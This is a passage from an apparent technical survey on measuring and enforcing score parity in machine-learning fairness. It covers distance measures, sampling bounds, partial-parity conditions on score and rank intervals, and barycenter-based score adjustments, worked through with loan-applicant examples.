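Standardized weights count thresholds more where many people have similar scores, which can change which disparity looks worse. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. With equally weighted thresholds, the gap between men and women was 0.161 in true positive rates and 0.118 in false positive rates. With standardized weights, the gap was larger in false positive rates (0.164) than in true positive rates (0.107), because most people in the data had low scores.

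The drawback is that the standardized measure depends on who applies. If group B had 1,000 applicants, the measure would rise from 0.071 to 0.076, even if both groups' score distributions stayed the same. It also gives little weight to thresholds that few applicants score near, even if the lender uses one of them.

Because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and total variation are insensitive to scale, they can be large even when the scores barely differ. If everyone in group A scored 0.50 and everyone in group B scored 0.51, both measures would be 1, while the Wasserstein-1 distance would be only 0.01. Whether this disparity is large depends on whether anyone sets a threshold between the two scores. If an insurer charges in proportion to the score, the Wasserstein-1 distance describes the difference in premiums much better.

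### Outliers

When scores lie between 0 and 1, one extreme score has little effect on the distances in the opening table. In a group of 100, changing one person's score can shift any of them by at most 0.01. The effect can be much larger when predictions have no natural upper limit. If a model's income prediction for one person in 100 rises from $50,000 to $5,050,000, the group's mean rises by $50,000, and the Wasserstein-1 distance can change by the same amount. Wasserstein-2 is even more sensitive because it squares the differences between predictions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance still changes by at most 0.01. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues give sensitivity to outliers as one reason to compare groups at chosen thresholds or quantiles instead of with transport distances.

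### What a small sample can show

An auditor usually wants to know about future applicants as well as the ones in the file, and a sample's distribution function is only an estimate of the underlying one. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once. If F is the true distribution function and F_n the one found in an independent random sample of n people, then

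P(max over t of |F_n(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 2n). For the 100 people in group B, the margin is √(3.69 / 200) = 0.136, so B's true selection rate is within about 14 percentage points of the observed one at every threshold. For a subgroup of 25 people, the margin is 27 points.

Comparing two groups adds their errors together. To be 95% sure that both margins hold, the auditor can allow each a 2.5% chance of failing, which widens each to 0.148. The true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is then within 0.296 of the observed 0.15, so it could be from 0 to about 0.45.

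A two-sample version of the inequality gives a tighter bound when the question is only whether the distributions could be identical. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, show that for two groups of equal size, the factor of 2 before the exponential is valid only if each group has at least 458 people. Smaller equal groups need a larger factor. For unequal groups of up to 200 people, a computer search found only three exceptions to the factor of 2, all with three people or fewer per group. For two groups of 100 with identical distributions, a factor of 2 would limit the probability of a gap of 0.15 or more to 0.21. The correct limit is somewhat higher because the groups are smaller than 458, so a gap of that size is weak evidence against score parity.

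The 200 applicants can still provide evidence of a gap. The inequality uses the same margin at every threshold, so the margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where selection rates vary most from sample to sample. At a threshold of 0.8, where the lender selects 20% of A and 5% of B, the rates vary much less. An auditor who had chosen this threshold before seeing the data could use an ordinary test for two proportions, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 6 to 24 percentage points. If the auditor had instead chosen 0.8 afterwards because the gap looked largest there, these results would overstate the evidence.

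The other distances also depend on sample size. The Wasserstein-1 distance never exceeds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same margins hold for it. Total variation is harder to estimate. If scores have many decimals and no two people share one, the total variation between the two samples is 1 even if the true distributions are identical. Han and colleagues therefore smooth each sample into a density curve before computing ABPC, and the result depends on the amount of smoothing. By their error rates, halving the typical error takes four times as many people for ABCC and between five and six times as many for ABPC. In their simulations, ABCC also had the lowest relative error.

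### Testing for approximate score parity

An auditor can use a permutation test to check whether chance alone could explain an observed distance. The auditor shuffles the group labels, computes the distance again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one. This works for any of the measures, although *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that permutation tests become impractical on large datasets.

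A p-value is a poor measure of how large a disparity is. Becker and colleagues ran permutation tests on a model of German credit risk, using data on 1,000 borrowers. A gap of 0.083 between men and women in true positive rates had a p-value of 0.04, while a gap of 0.291 in how often men and women with the same score were good risks had a p-value of 0.35. On census data for 32,561 people, every gap they tested was significant, including some of about 0.05.

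With enough data, almost any model fails a test for exact equality, so testing whether the gap exceeds some tolerance is more useful. In *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) say that a model has ε-approximate strong demographic parity if the average gap over all thresholds is at most ε. The auditor chooses ε and a minimum expected benefit, such as a lender's profit, and the null hypothesis is that the model meets both conditions. The test statistic measures how far the distribution of people's characteristics in the sample would have to shift for both conditions to hold, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if this value is large. In large samples, the test wrongly rejects an acceptable model no more often than the auditor allows, but its cutoff is cautious, so it can miss real violations.

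Their formula has a more serious problem as a measure of score parity. It applies the model's rules for groups A and B to the same distribution of characteristics, so it compares the scores that the same people would get if the model treated them all as members of A and then all as members of B. A model that ignores group membership therefore has a gap of zero, even if one group has lower incomes and much lower scores as a result. The formula agrees with score parity when the characteristics have the same distribution in both groups, as in the simulated pricing example that Chen and colleagues use. To test score parity on real applicants, an auditor would have to use each group's own characteristics.

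If the auditor's null hypothesis is that the model is fair, a small sample will usually fail to reject it, so a firm could pass by providing little data. To show that a gap is small, the auditor should instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the tolerance. Even if the two observed distributions were identical, an auditor using Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margins would need about 3,500 people in each group to show with 95% confidence that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.05.

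## Conditions on intervals of scores and on intervals of ranks

Score parity applies to the whole scale, but a lender or an employer may use only part of it. A lender that breaks even at a score of 0.86 rejects everyone who scores 0.2 or 0.4, so its approvals are unaffected if 20 people in group A score 0.2 and only 10 in group B do. Partial score parity requires equal distributions only in a chosen region. The region can be an interval of scores, such as 0.4 to 0.6, or an interval of within-group ranks, such as everyone between the top 20% and the top 40% of their own group. The same set of scores can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the other.

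### Scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and ranks from 20% to 40%

A person's within-group rank is the share of their own group that scores higher. Suppose we line up the 100 loan applicants in each group from highest score to lowest, breaking ties at random.

| Place in own group | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 to 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 21 to 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 51 to 80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
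| 81 to 90 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 91 to 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The people with ranks from 20% to 40% are in places 21 to 40. All of them score 0.6 in both groups, so the rank condition holds exactly. The score condition fails on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which contains the scores of 60% of group A and 85% of group B.

An interval of within-group ranks always contains the same share of each group, whatever their scores, while a score interval can contain most of one group and hardly anyone in another. If everyone in A scored 0.7 and everyone in B scored 0.3, the share scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 would be zero in both groups, and an auditor who compared only these shares would find no difference between the groups.

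A stricter condition on a score interval requires F_A(t) = F_B(t) for every t in the interval. The groups then have equal selection rates at every threshold in the interval. The example with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fails this condition, since any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 selects all of A and none of B.

For continuous scores, the stricter condition can also be stated in terms of ranks. If the distribution functions agree from score u to score v, the two groups also have the same scores at every rank from 1 − F(v) to 1 − F(u). In practice, the two versions differ in which interval stays fixed when the model or the applicants change. A lender whose threshold comes from its costs would fix the interval of scores, while an employer with a set number of jobs would fix the interval of ranks, because its score threshold changes with the applicants. If a firm converts probabilities into points, it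 also has to convert the ends of a score interval, but the ranks stay the same.

### Bins

An auditor can also cut the scale into bins and compare the share of each group that falls in each bin. These shares match across groups if and only if the groups' distribution functions are equal at every edge between bins, so comparing bins tests label parity at each edge.

With a single edge at 0.4, the loan applicants' scores meet the condition, because half of each group is in each bin. A second edge at 0.6 splits the upper bin into 30% and 20% of group A, but 45% and 5% of group B. New York City's rule for hiring tools uses only one edge, the median score, and compares the share of each group above it.

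Matching the groups on finer bins puts a tighter limit on the gap in their selection rates. Between two edges where the groups match, both distribution functions lie between the same two values, so the gap at any threshold there can't exceed the share of each group in that bin. If ten matching bins each hold 10% of each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most 0.10. Matching quartiles only limit it to 0.25, which is more than the loan applicants' unadjusted distance of 0.15.

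### Strong and weak partial parity

He, Huang and colleagues worked out the rank version in detail in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters* (2025), which they later published as *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints* (2026). Their strong partial parity requires people whose within-group rank lies between α and β to have the same score distribution in every group. With an interval from 0% to 20%, the top fifth of each group must have the same score distribution, and the scores of the other four fifths are unrestricted.

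To measure a violation, take a threshold at which a group's selection rate is r. The people above the interval pass the threshold first, followed by the people in it, so the share of the interval that passes is

c(r) = (min(r, β) − min(r, α)) / (β − α).

This share is 0 when r is at most α and rises linearly to 1 at r = β. The strong violation is the largest difference in c between two groups at any threshold. The weak violation is the difference at one given threshold.

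Under exact strong partial parity, any threshold with a selection rate inside the interval for one group has the same selection rate for every group. If group A's rate at some threshold lies strictly between α and β, then c is strictly between 0 and 1 for A. Group B must have the same c, and only one selection rate gives that value, so B's rate equals A's.

For the converse, suppose the rates match at every such threshold. A violation would then need a threshold where one group's rate is at most α and the other's is at least β. If we raise that threshold until the higher rate is inside the interval, the lower rate stays at or below α, so the two rates differ at a threshold where we assumed they match. He and colleagues assume continuous scores, which this step requires because a rate could otherwise jump over the interval.

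The weak version can miss large gaps in selection rates. Suppose the interval is 5% to 30% and the lender's threshold selects 35% of one group and 70% of the other. Everyone with a rank between 5% and 30% gets a loan in both groups, so c is 1 for both and the violation is zero, even though people in one group are twice as likely to get a loan. The strong version doesn't rule out this gap either, but it does guarantee equal rates at thresholds high enough to bring the rates between 5% and 30%. A model can also satisfy the weak constraint by moving both groups' selection rates out of the interval, so it would be sensible to check the difference in selection rates as well.

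### Choosing the interval

He et al. recommend an interval that contains the historical selection rate, such as the share of past applicants who got loans. They reason that people mostly dispute close decisions. To choose among several such intervals, they suggest training a model without constraints and picking the interval where it violates the condition most.

The result depends heavily on the choice, as the formula shows for the loan applicants.

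| Interval of ranks | Strong violation |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.15 |
| 0% to 25% | 0.60 |
| 5% to 20% | 1.00 |
| 20% to 40% | 0 |

For the same 200 people and scores, a lender with a threshold of 0.8 selects 20% of A and 5% of B. Between ranks 5% and 20%, it selects everyone in A and nobody in B, so the violation on that interval is the largest possible. Between ranks 20% and 40%, it selects nobody in either group, so a firm that chose that interval could report perfect parity.

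The formula divides by the width of the interval, so narrowing an interval around a gap increases the violation even if no score changes. A search for the interval with the largest violation should therefore compare intervals of equal width, or it will tend to pick a narrow one that covers few people. Because of the same division, a limit of 0.1 on the violation allows a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates if the interval covers everyone, but only 2.5 points if it runs from 5% to 30%.

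### Training a model under the constraint

The definition is awkward to enforce directly because the people in the interval change whenever the model does. He and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition on selection rates. If κ is the largest violation allowed, then for every p from α to β − κ(β − α), there must be a single threshold that selects at least p and at most p + κ(β − α) of every group.

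For example, with an interval of 5% to 30% and κ = 0.1, some threshold must select between 10% and 12.5% of the women and between 10% and 12.5% of the men. The same must hold for every range from p to p + 2.5 percentage points, where p runs from 5% to 27.5%. When κ is zero, there must be a threshold for each p that selects exactly p of every group.

When the violation is at most κ, one such threshold is the lowest of the thresholds that each select exactly a fraction p of a single group. It selects a fraction p of one group and at least p of the others, and the limit on the violation keeps the others from exceeding p + κ(β − α). He and colleagues also prove the converse. In training, they check ten equally spaced values of p.

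A selection rate jumps whenever somebody crosses the threshold, which is a problem for training methods that follow slopes. He and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp. Their scores can be any number, with 0 corresponding to a predicted probability of one half. If x is a person's score minus the threshold, the person counts as 0 when x is below −0.5, as 1 when x is above 0.5, and as x + 0.5 in between. The ramp is the difference of two simpler functions:

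max(x + 0.5, 0) − max(x − 0.5, 0).

Each of these is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. Convex problems are comparatively easy to solve, but a difference of convex functions is usually not convex. The algorithm therefore replaces the subtracted function with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, solves the new convex problem approximately, and repeats from the new solution. A convex function never falls below such a line, so any model that satisfies the simplified constraint also satisfies the original ramp constraint.

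Training starts from a model that gives everyone the same score. In each round, the algorithm reduces the prediction loss if the constraints nearly hold, and otherwise reduces the worst violation. He and colleagues prove that it gets close to a point where no small change would improve the model without breaking a constraint, though this may not be the best model overall. Halving the allowed error takes roughly 16 times as much computation.

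They tested the method on three datasets.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups | Interval of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 5% to 30% |
| Bank | 41,188 | Client takes out a term deposit | Ages 25 to 60, and other ages | 0% to 25% |
| Law school | 20,798 | Student passes the bar exam at the first attempt | White and non-white | 70% to 100% |

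With strong constraints, their method was more accurate than four alternatives at every level of partial parity on all three datasets. With weak constraints, this was also true on the law school dataset. On a9a and bank, it was the most accurate when the violation was 0.15 or less, and about as accurate as the others when larger violations were acceptable. Their plots for the strong constraint cover accuracies from 81% to 86% on a9a and from 87% to 91% on the other two, so the constraint lowered accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

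Three of the alternatives enforce different conditions, such as a 50% chance that a random woman outscores a random man, so we could expect them to do worse on partial parity. The fourth is a fairer comparison because it adds the partial parity violation to the prediction loss as a penalty. None of the four enforces full score parity, so the experiments don't measure how much more accurate a model can be when it only has to meet the narrower condition.

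He and colleagues also plotted one group's selection rate against the other's as the threshold changed. As κ fell, the curve's slope in the interval approached one, which they take as a sign that partial parity mostly held. But a slope of one isn't enough to establish partial parity. If one group's rate were always 5 points higher than the other's, the slope would still be one, but the violation on the interval from 5% to 30% would be 0.2.

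### Parity at chosen quantiles and thresholds

Some rules refer to a few points on the distribution. Charpentier and colleagues note in their 2026 work on regression that the EU's Pay Transparency Directive and the UK's gender pay gap regulations require employers to report medians and quartiles. They propose a condition with a list of thresholds z₁, z₂, … and a list of shares ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …. Every group must have exactly the share ℓ₁ of its members at or below z₁, the share ℓ₂ at or below z₂, and so on. The loan applicants already meet this condition for a threshold of 0.4 and a share of 50%. This fixes the median of both groups at 0.4, so the condition can also be read as one on quantiles.

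Their method adjusts the predictions of an existing model, and it needs to know each person's group. New predictions come from a grid of K allowed values. For a person in group s with original prediction f, the best new prediction is the grid value y that minimizes

π_s (y − f)² + (the sum of λ_{s,m} over all thresholds z_m with y ≤ z_m),

where π_s is the group's share of the population. The first term is the cost of moving the prediction. Each λ works like a fee for staying at or below a threshold, or like a reward if it is negative. The algorithm chooses the fees so that the required share of each group ends up below each threshold.

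The formula also shows whose predictions change. Suppose there is one threshold at 0.5, the group is half the population, and its penalty is 0.005. Moving a prediction up by a distance d adds 0.5d² to the loss, which is less than the penalty if d is below 0.1. With a fine grid, everyone from just above 0.4 to 0.5 moves to just above 0.5, and everyone else keeps their prediction. As a result, people who started at 0.39 and 0.41 end up more than 0.1 apart, and people who started at 0.41 and 0.49 end up with the same score.

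If the lender later raises its threshold to 0.55, it rejects everyone the adjustment lifted. Charpentier and colleagues warn that the adjustment can change the ranking near a cutoff and create discontinuities. Parity at one point is therefore a poor choice for an institution that may move its threshold.

This condition has two variants. The first drops the prescribed shares and only requires each group to have the same share below each threshold as the whole population. The λ values at each threshold then add up to zero, so a penalty for one group must be balanced by rewards for others. If every grid value is a threshold, this becomes full score parity on the grid. The second variant covers a whole score interval. It fixes the share of each group below each end of the interval and matches the groups' distribution functions at many thresholds in between. This is close to strong partial parity,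 except that it also specifies which scores belong to the chosen ranks.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected violation is at most

C × (√(1/N) + K²/N),

where N is the number of people used for the adjustment and C is a constant that depends on the groups. This holds however bad the original model is, and the adjustment doesn't require true outcomes for those N people. But each of their 30 simulations had 4,000 people in total and a grid of 201 values. Even if all 4,000 had gone into the adjustment, K²/N would be about 10, and no violation can exceed 1. Unless C is very small, the bound is uninformative for their own experiment. They suggest setting K to the cube root of N, which would have given a grid of about 16 values.

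In these simulations, with thresholds at the quartiles, the adjustment substantially reduced the gaps at the thresholds and preserved much of the pattern elsewhere. The same happened with data on violent crime in 1,994 US communities, split into two groups by the proportion of African-American residents. Adjusting at a few thresholds typically reduced predictive performance less than matching the whole distribution did.

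They measure the effect of the adjustment by the distance between the adjusted and the original predictions. This distance equals the accuracy lost only if the original model is already the best possible one. They also acknowledge that the distance can be large when the prescribed shares are far from a group's original distribution.

### Parity above a threshold

Selecting equal shares of two groups doesn't guarantee that the selected people have similar scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of the loan applicants in each group, but the approved applicants have an average score of 0.72 in A and 0.63 in B. Suh and Uryasev point out in *Fair Classification with Tail-Distribution Constraints* that this matters when consequences depend on how far a score lies above the threshold, as with credit limits.

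Le Nhat and colleagues require the distribution functions to be equal at every score from a threshold z upward. A hospital might use this condition to give high-risk patients the same distribution of scores in every group. In one version of the method, the user also chooses the share p of each group that must score z or less. Any model that satisfies this version also satisfies exact strong partial parity for the top 1 − p of each group.

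The adjustment with the smallest average squared change gives people in the top 1 − p of their group the weighted average of all groups' scores at their rank, which is the same averaging that produces full score parity. If that average is below z, they receive a score just above z. Everyone else keeps their score, except that scores above z drop to z.

Suppose the lender wants 20% of each group to score above 0.7. The top five people in each group already have 0.9. The people in places 6 to 20 score 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, so all thirty get the average, 0.75. Nobody else's score changes. The groups now have the same distribution of scores above 0.7, but 20 people in A and 10 in B still score 0.2.

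Le Nhat and colleagues also let the algorithm choose p to change the scores as little as possible. The plan above changes thirty scores by 0.15, a total squared change of 30 × 0.15² = 0.675. For these applicants, the smallest change that matches the distributions above 0.7 is to lower fifteen people in A from 0.9 to 0.7, a total of 15 × 0.2² = 0.60. This leaves five people above the threshold in each group, so fifteen people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one.

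With a threshold of 0.65, lowering those fifteen people's scores would have a total cost of 0.94, so the minimum-cost solution would again leave 20 people above the threshold in each group. So a 0.05 difference in the threshold determines whether ten or forty people get loans. An institution that cares about this number should set p itself.

The caps can produce odd distributions. In a simulation with z = 0 and p = 0.5, one group had a gap in its scores below the threshold, and the other had a cluster of identical scores. Le Nhat and colleagues describe the cluster as just above the threshold, but under their formula it is exactly at the threshold, because the two groups have identical distributions above that point. The cluster consists of people from the lower half of the higher-scoring group whose scores the cap lowered to 0.

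The expected violation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the original model. Le Nhat and colleagues also tested the method on the crime data, on the grades of 22,342 law students and on house values in 20,640 Californian areas, repeating each test 20 times. As they lowered z, the constraint covered more of the distribution, the prediction error rose and the overall Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance fell. The results ranged from those of the original model to those of full score parity. This is the most direct evidence that constraining a narrower region reduces accuracy less, although the groups in the housing data were northern and southern California, which are not protected groups in the usual sense.

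### An earlier condition on people with the same outcome

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, had already proposed constraints at chosen points. They imagine a bank that hasn't chosen a threshold but knows that it will be high, because the bank wants few defaults. The bank wants creditworthy people in both groups to have similar chances of a loan at any threshold it might use. Like partial score parity, this condition applies only to a region, but it compares people with the same true outcome.

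If a share *a* of one group's creditworthy applicants score above a threshold, the same share of the other group's creditworthy applicants should score above it too. Plotting the second group's share against the first's for every *a* gives a version of the ROC curve, which compares two distributions of scores. If the distributions are identical, the curve is a diagonal line. Vogel and colleagues penalize the curve's distance from the diagonal at a few chosen values of *a*.

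Earlier constraints used the area under a ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a random person from one set outscores a random person from another. In the bank example, creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to outscore a random defaulter. But at a threshold of 0.85, the bank turns down 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. The two rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where about a quarter of the people who would default get loans.

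Vogel and colleagues prove that a few points can control the whole curve. If the curve is within ε of the diagonal at every chosen point, and h is the widest spacing between neighboring points, counting 0 and 1, then it is everywhere within

ε + h × (b + B) / 2b

of the diagonal, where b and B are the lowest and highest densities of the scores. The factor after h is never below 1. But the curve never falls, so the argument for bins applies here too and gives a limit of ε + h without any assumption about densities.

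In practice, constraints at two points worked much better than the bound guarantees. Vogel and colleagues set them at 1/8 and 1/4 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and on US census income data. The curves then almost matched the diagonal from 0 to 1/4. The effect on ranking accuracy was minor for COMPAS and more noticeable for income. A constraint on AUC alone had left non-reoffending African-American defendants with slightly more ranking errors in the top quarter of COMPAS scores, where a court might set a threshold for denying bail.

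### Gaps outside the interval

The main argument for partial conditions is that full parity reduces accuracy by changing scores that have no effect on decisions. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of ranking accuracy from strict fairness constraints as a common problem in healthcare, finance and criminal justice. A model with full parity also has partial parity on every interval, so the most accurate model under a partial condition is at least as accurate as the most accurate model under full parity. The exception is a partial condition that also sets the share of each group that must fall below a threshold, because a model with full parity may have a different share.

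One objection to these conditions is that whoever chooses the interval also chooses whom it protects. He and colleagues defend focusing on close decisions partly by arguing that unfairness among clear acceptances and rejections is less likely to cause controversy. That is a weak justification, since a model may have placed people far below the threshold precisely because it underrates their group. A rank interval helps somewhat, because it includes the same share of the underrated group wherever its members score.

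Enforcing parity at one threshold can also widen gaps at others. Suppose scores in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scores in group B evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 selects 30% of A and 10% of B. The simplest correction is to add a constant to every score in B, and a constant of 0.1 gives exact parity at 0.7.

| Threshold | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
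| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The largest gap at any threshold rises from 25 to 35 percentage points, and a 20-point gap appears at 0.5, where the groups had been equal. A more flexible model can avoid this by stretching B's scores as well as shifting them, but a partial constraint does not require it to. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and that a firm could use them to comply only superficially.

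Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, instead apply a looser condition to everyone by limiting the distance between the groups' whole score distributions. In one version, the groups' scores at the same within-group rank can differ by at most ε. For two groups, the adjustment with the smallest squared change keeps their weighted average score at each rank and reduces any difference above ε to ε.

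With a tolerance of 0.1, the loan applicants ranked 6 to 20 would score 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, instead of 0.9 and 0.6. Those ranked 81 to 90 would score 0.25 and 0.35. The tolerance applies at every rank, but a lender with a threshold of 0.75 would still approve 20% of A and 5% of B. The adjustment only reduces the width of the range of thresholds with this gap from 0.3 to 0.1. If the threshold is likely to fall in that range, a partial constraint there protects applicants better than a general tolerance.

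A partial condition is most convincing when the institution can name the thresholds it might use and chooses an interval that covers them all before looking at the scores. Charpentier and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen points along with results for other choices. An auditor should also ask for the largest gap in selection rates over the whole scale. This requires no further data and would reveal a correction like the one that added 0.1 to everyone in B.

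## Adjusting or training scores so that the distributions match

An institution that wants score parity can adjust the scores of a trained model or change how it trains the model. Adjustment is simpler, and researchers have worked out the smallest loss of accuracy it can cause. The usual adjustment method requires the institution to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

### Averaging the scores at each position

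The standard adjustment gives everyone the average of the scores that all groups have at that person's position. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derived it independently. For a person in group g with score s, first find p = F_g(s), the share of the group that scores s or less. Then look up the score at the same share in every group, and average these scores with each group's share of the population, π_a, as its weight:

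new score = Σ_a π_a Q_a(F_g(s)).

Suppose groups A and B have five people each.

| Position in own group | Score in A | Score in B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the lender approves three people in A and one in B before the adjustment, and two in each after it. The order within each group stays the same. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) traces this property directly to the formula. The adjustment doesn't need true outcomes, so a lender can estimate F and Q from any sample of applicants whose group it knows, including people it turned down.

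With two groups, the smaller group's scores change more. If A made up 80% of applicants, the lowest scorer in each group would get 0.26, so the one in A would lose 0.04 and the one in B would gain 0.16. The average score over all applicants doesn't change, because four people lose 0.04 for each one who gains 0.16. Applied to salaries, the formula likewise leaves the total payroll unchanged. Chzhen and colleagues calculate that it costs the employer extra whenever the majority earns more, but their calculation includes only one person from each group.

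### Why this adjustment costs the least

Let η be the true expected outcome given everything the model knows about a person, such as the true probability of repayment. For any score g, the expected squared error has two parts:

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − η)² + E(η − g)².

No model can avoid the first part, so the best score with parity is the one closest to η among those with the same distribution in every group.

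Suppose the lender has already chosen the common distribution and only has to decide who gets which score. Keeping the old order within each group gives the smallest total squared change. If two people in a group have scores of 0.3 and 0.5 and get 0.2 and 0.4, the squared changes add up to 0.02. If they get 0.4 and 0.2 instead, the total is 0.10. The lender then has to choose only one new score q for each position p in the order. The weighted sum of squared changes, Σ_a π_a (Q_a(p) − q)², is smallest when q is the weighted average of the groups' old scores at that position, Σ_a π_a Q_a(p).

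The resulting distribution is the barycenter, the single distribution that lies closest on average to the score distributions of all groups. Closeness here means the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the average squared difference between scores at the same position. Both groups of researchers prove that the smallest possible increase in squared error is

added error = Σ_a π_a W₂²(scores in group a, barycenter).

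In the example, the scores in each group change by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05. The average of the squared changes is 0.011, so the mean squared error would rise by 0.011 if the original scores were the true expectations. If they weren't, the error could rise by more or less than that, or even fall, as it might if the model had underrated everyone in B.

For two groups, the formula simplifies to π_A π_B times the average squared gap between scores at the same position. This can't be less than π_A π_B times the squared difference between the groups' average outcomes, which can be calculated without a model. In the data on US communities, the average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other. The groups are almost equal in size, so parity adds at least 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012 to the squared error of an ideal model. When Chzhen and colleagues adjusted a random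 forest (an average of many decision trees) on these data, its error rose by 0.013, from 0.020 to 0.033. Nearly all of that increase seems to come from the difference in average crime rates, so no other method of achieving parity could have avoided it.

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) separates the squared error added by making the distributions match into parts due to differences in average and in spread. For normally distributed scores, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the made-up SAT example, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. With equal numbers of each, the common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation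 of 75, so a woman with 750 and a man with 500 both get 625. The added squared error is 0.25 × (150² + 50²) = 6,250, and 90% of it comes from the difference in averages. Adding a constant to every man's score could close the gap in averages but would leave the difference in spread.

### Other measures of error

Squared error isn't always the right loss function, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* extends the theory to many others. Under a condition that most common loss functions meet, the best fair score is still an increasing function of a person's position in their group, and the function is the same for every group. Any such function gives exact parity, so it is enough to find the most accurate one. At each position, the best shared score minimizes the weighted average of the groups' expected losses.

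Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probabilities, also gives the weighted average. Absolute error gives the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions, and this median generally has no formula.

The choice of common distribution can determine which group's scores change. Jiang and colleagues minimize the average absolute change in scores, instead of the average squared change, to change as few decisions as possible on average over thresholds. The best score at each position is then a weighted median of the groups' scores. With two groups of unequal size, this is the larger group's score. If A were 80% of applicants, everyone in A would keep their score and everyone in B would get the score of the person at the same position in A. On average over thresholds, 4% of decisions would change, compared with 6.4% under weighted averaging. If B were the larger group, everyone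 in A would drop to B's scores.

### Partial adjustment

An institution can also close only part of the gap. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, measure unfairness by the sum in the cost formula and let a share ε of the original unfairness remain. As Tierny and colleagues restate the result, the most accurate score is then a mixture:

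√ε × original score + (1 − √ε) × fully adjusted score.

The mixture's added error is (1 − √ε)² times the error that full parity would add. This follows from treating the original scores as lying at a distance D from parity, where D² is the error that full parity would add. Scores at a distance of √ε D from parity must be at least (1 − √ε)D from the original ones, and the mixture is exactly that far from them.

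| Unfairness remaining | Weight on original score | Added error for the ten people | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0110 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.0089 | 81% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.0028 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Removing the first half of the unfairness accounts for 9% of the total increase in error, while removing the last 1% accounts for 19%. Simulations by Wang and colleagues show a similar pattern. With three groups, the squared error was 1.14 when they allowed the original distance between groups, 1.78 when they allowed half of it, and 3.67 when they required exact parity. Allowing half the distance thus avoided 75% of the increase, in line with the formula.

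The loss of accuracy was much smaller on real data. Wang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 adults in California and compared white with non-white adults. The model explained 58.2% of the variation in a test sample, and full adjustment lowered this by 0.8 percentage points while removing over 90% of the gap. The groups' predictions were close before adjustment, with a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.19, so the formula gives an added squared error of at most 0.25 × 0.19² = 0.009.

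What "half the gap" means depends on the distance. Wang and colleagues derived the best adjustment for three Wasserstein distances. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, added one for total variation, the largest difference between the groups' shares in any set of scores. Halving each distance for the ten people gives these scores:

| Distance halved | Scores in A | Scores in B | Added error |
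|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap (Wasserstein-1) | 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Root of average squared gap (Wasserstein-2) | 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.725, 0.875 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.575, 0.825 | 0.00275 |
| Largest gap at any position | 0.275, 0.475, 0.575, 0.725, 0.9 | 0.125, 0.325, 0.425, 0.575, 0.8 | 0.0015 |
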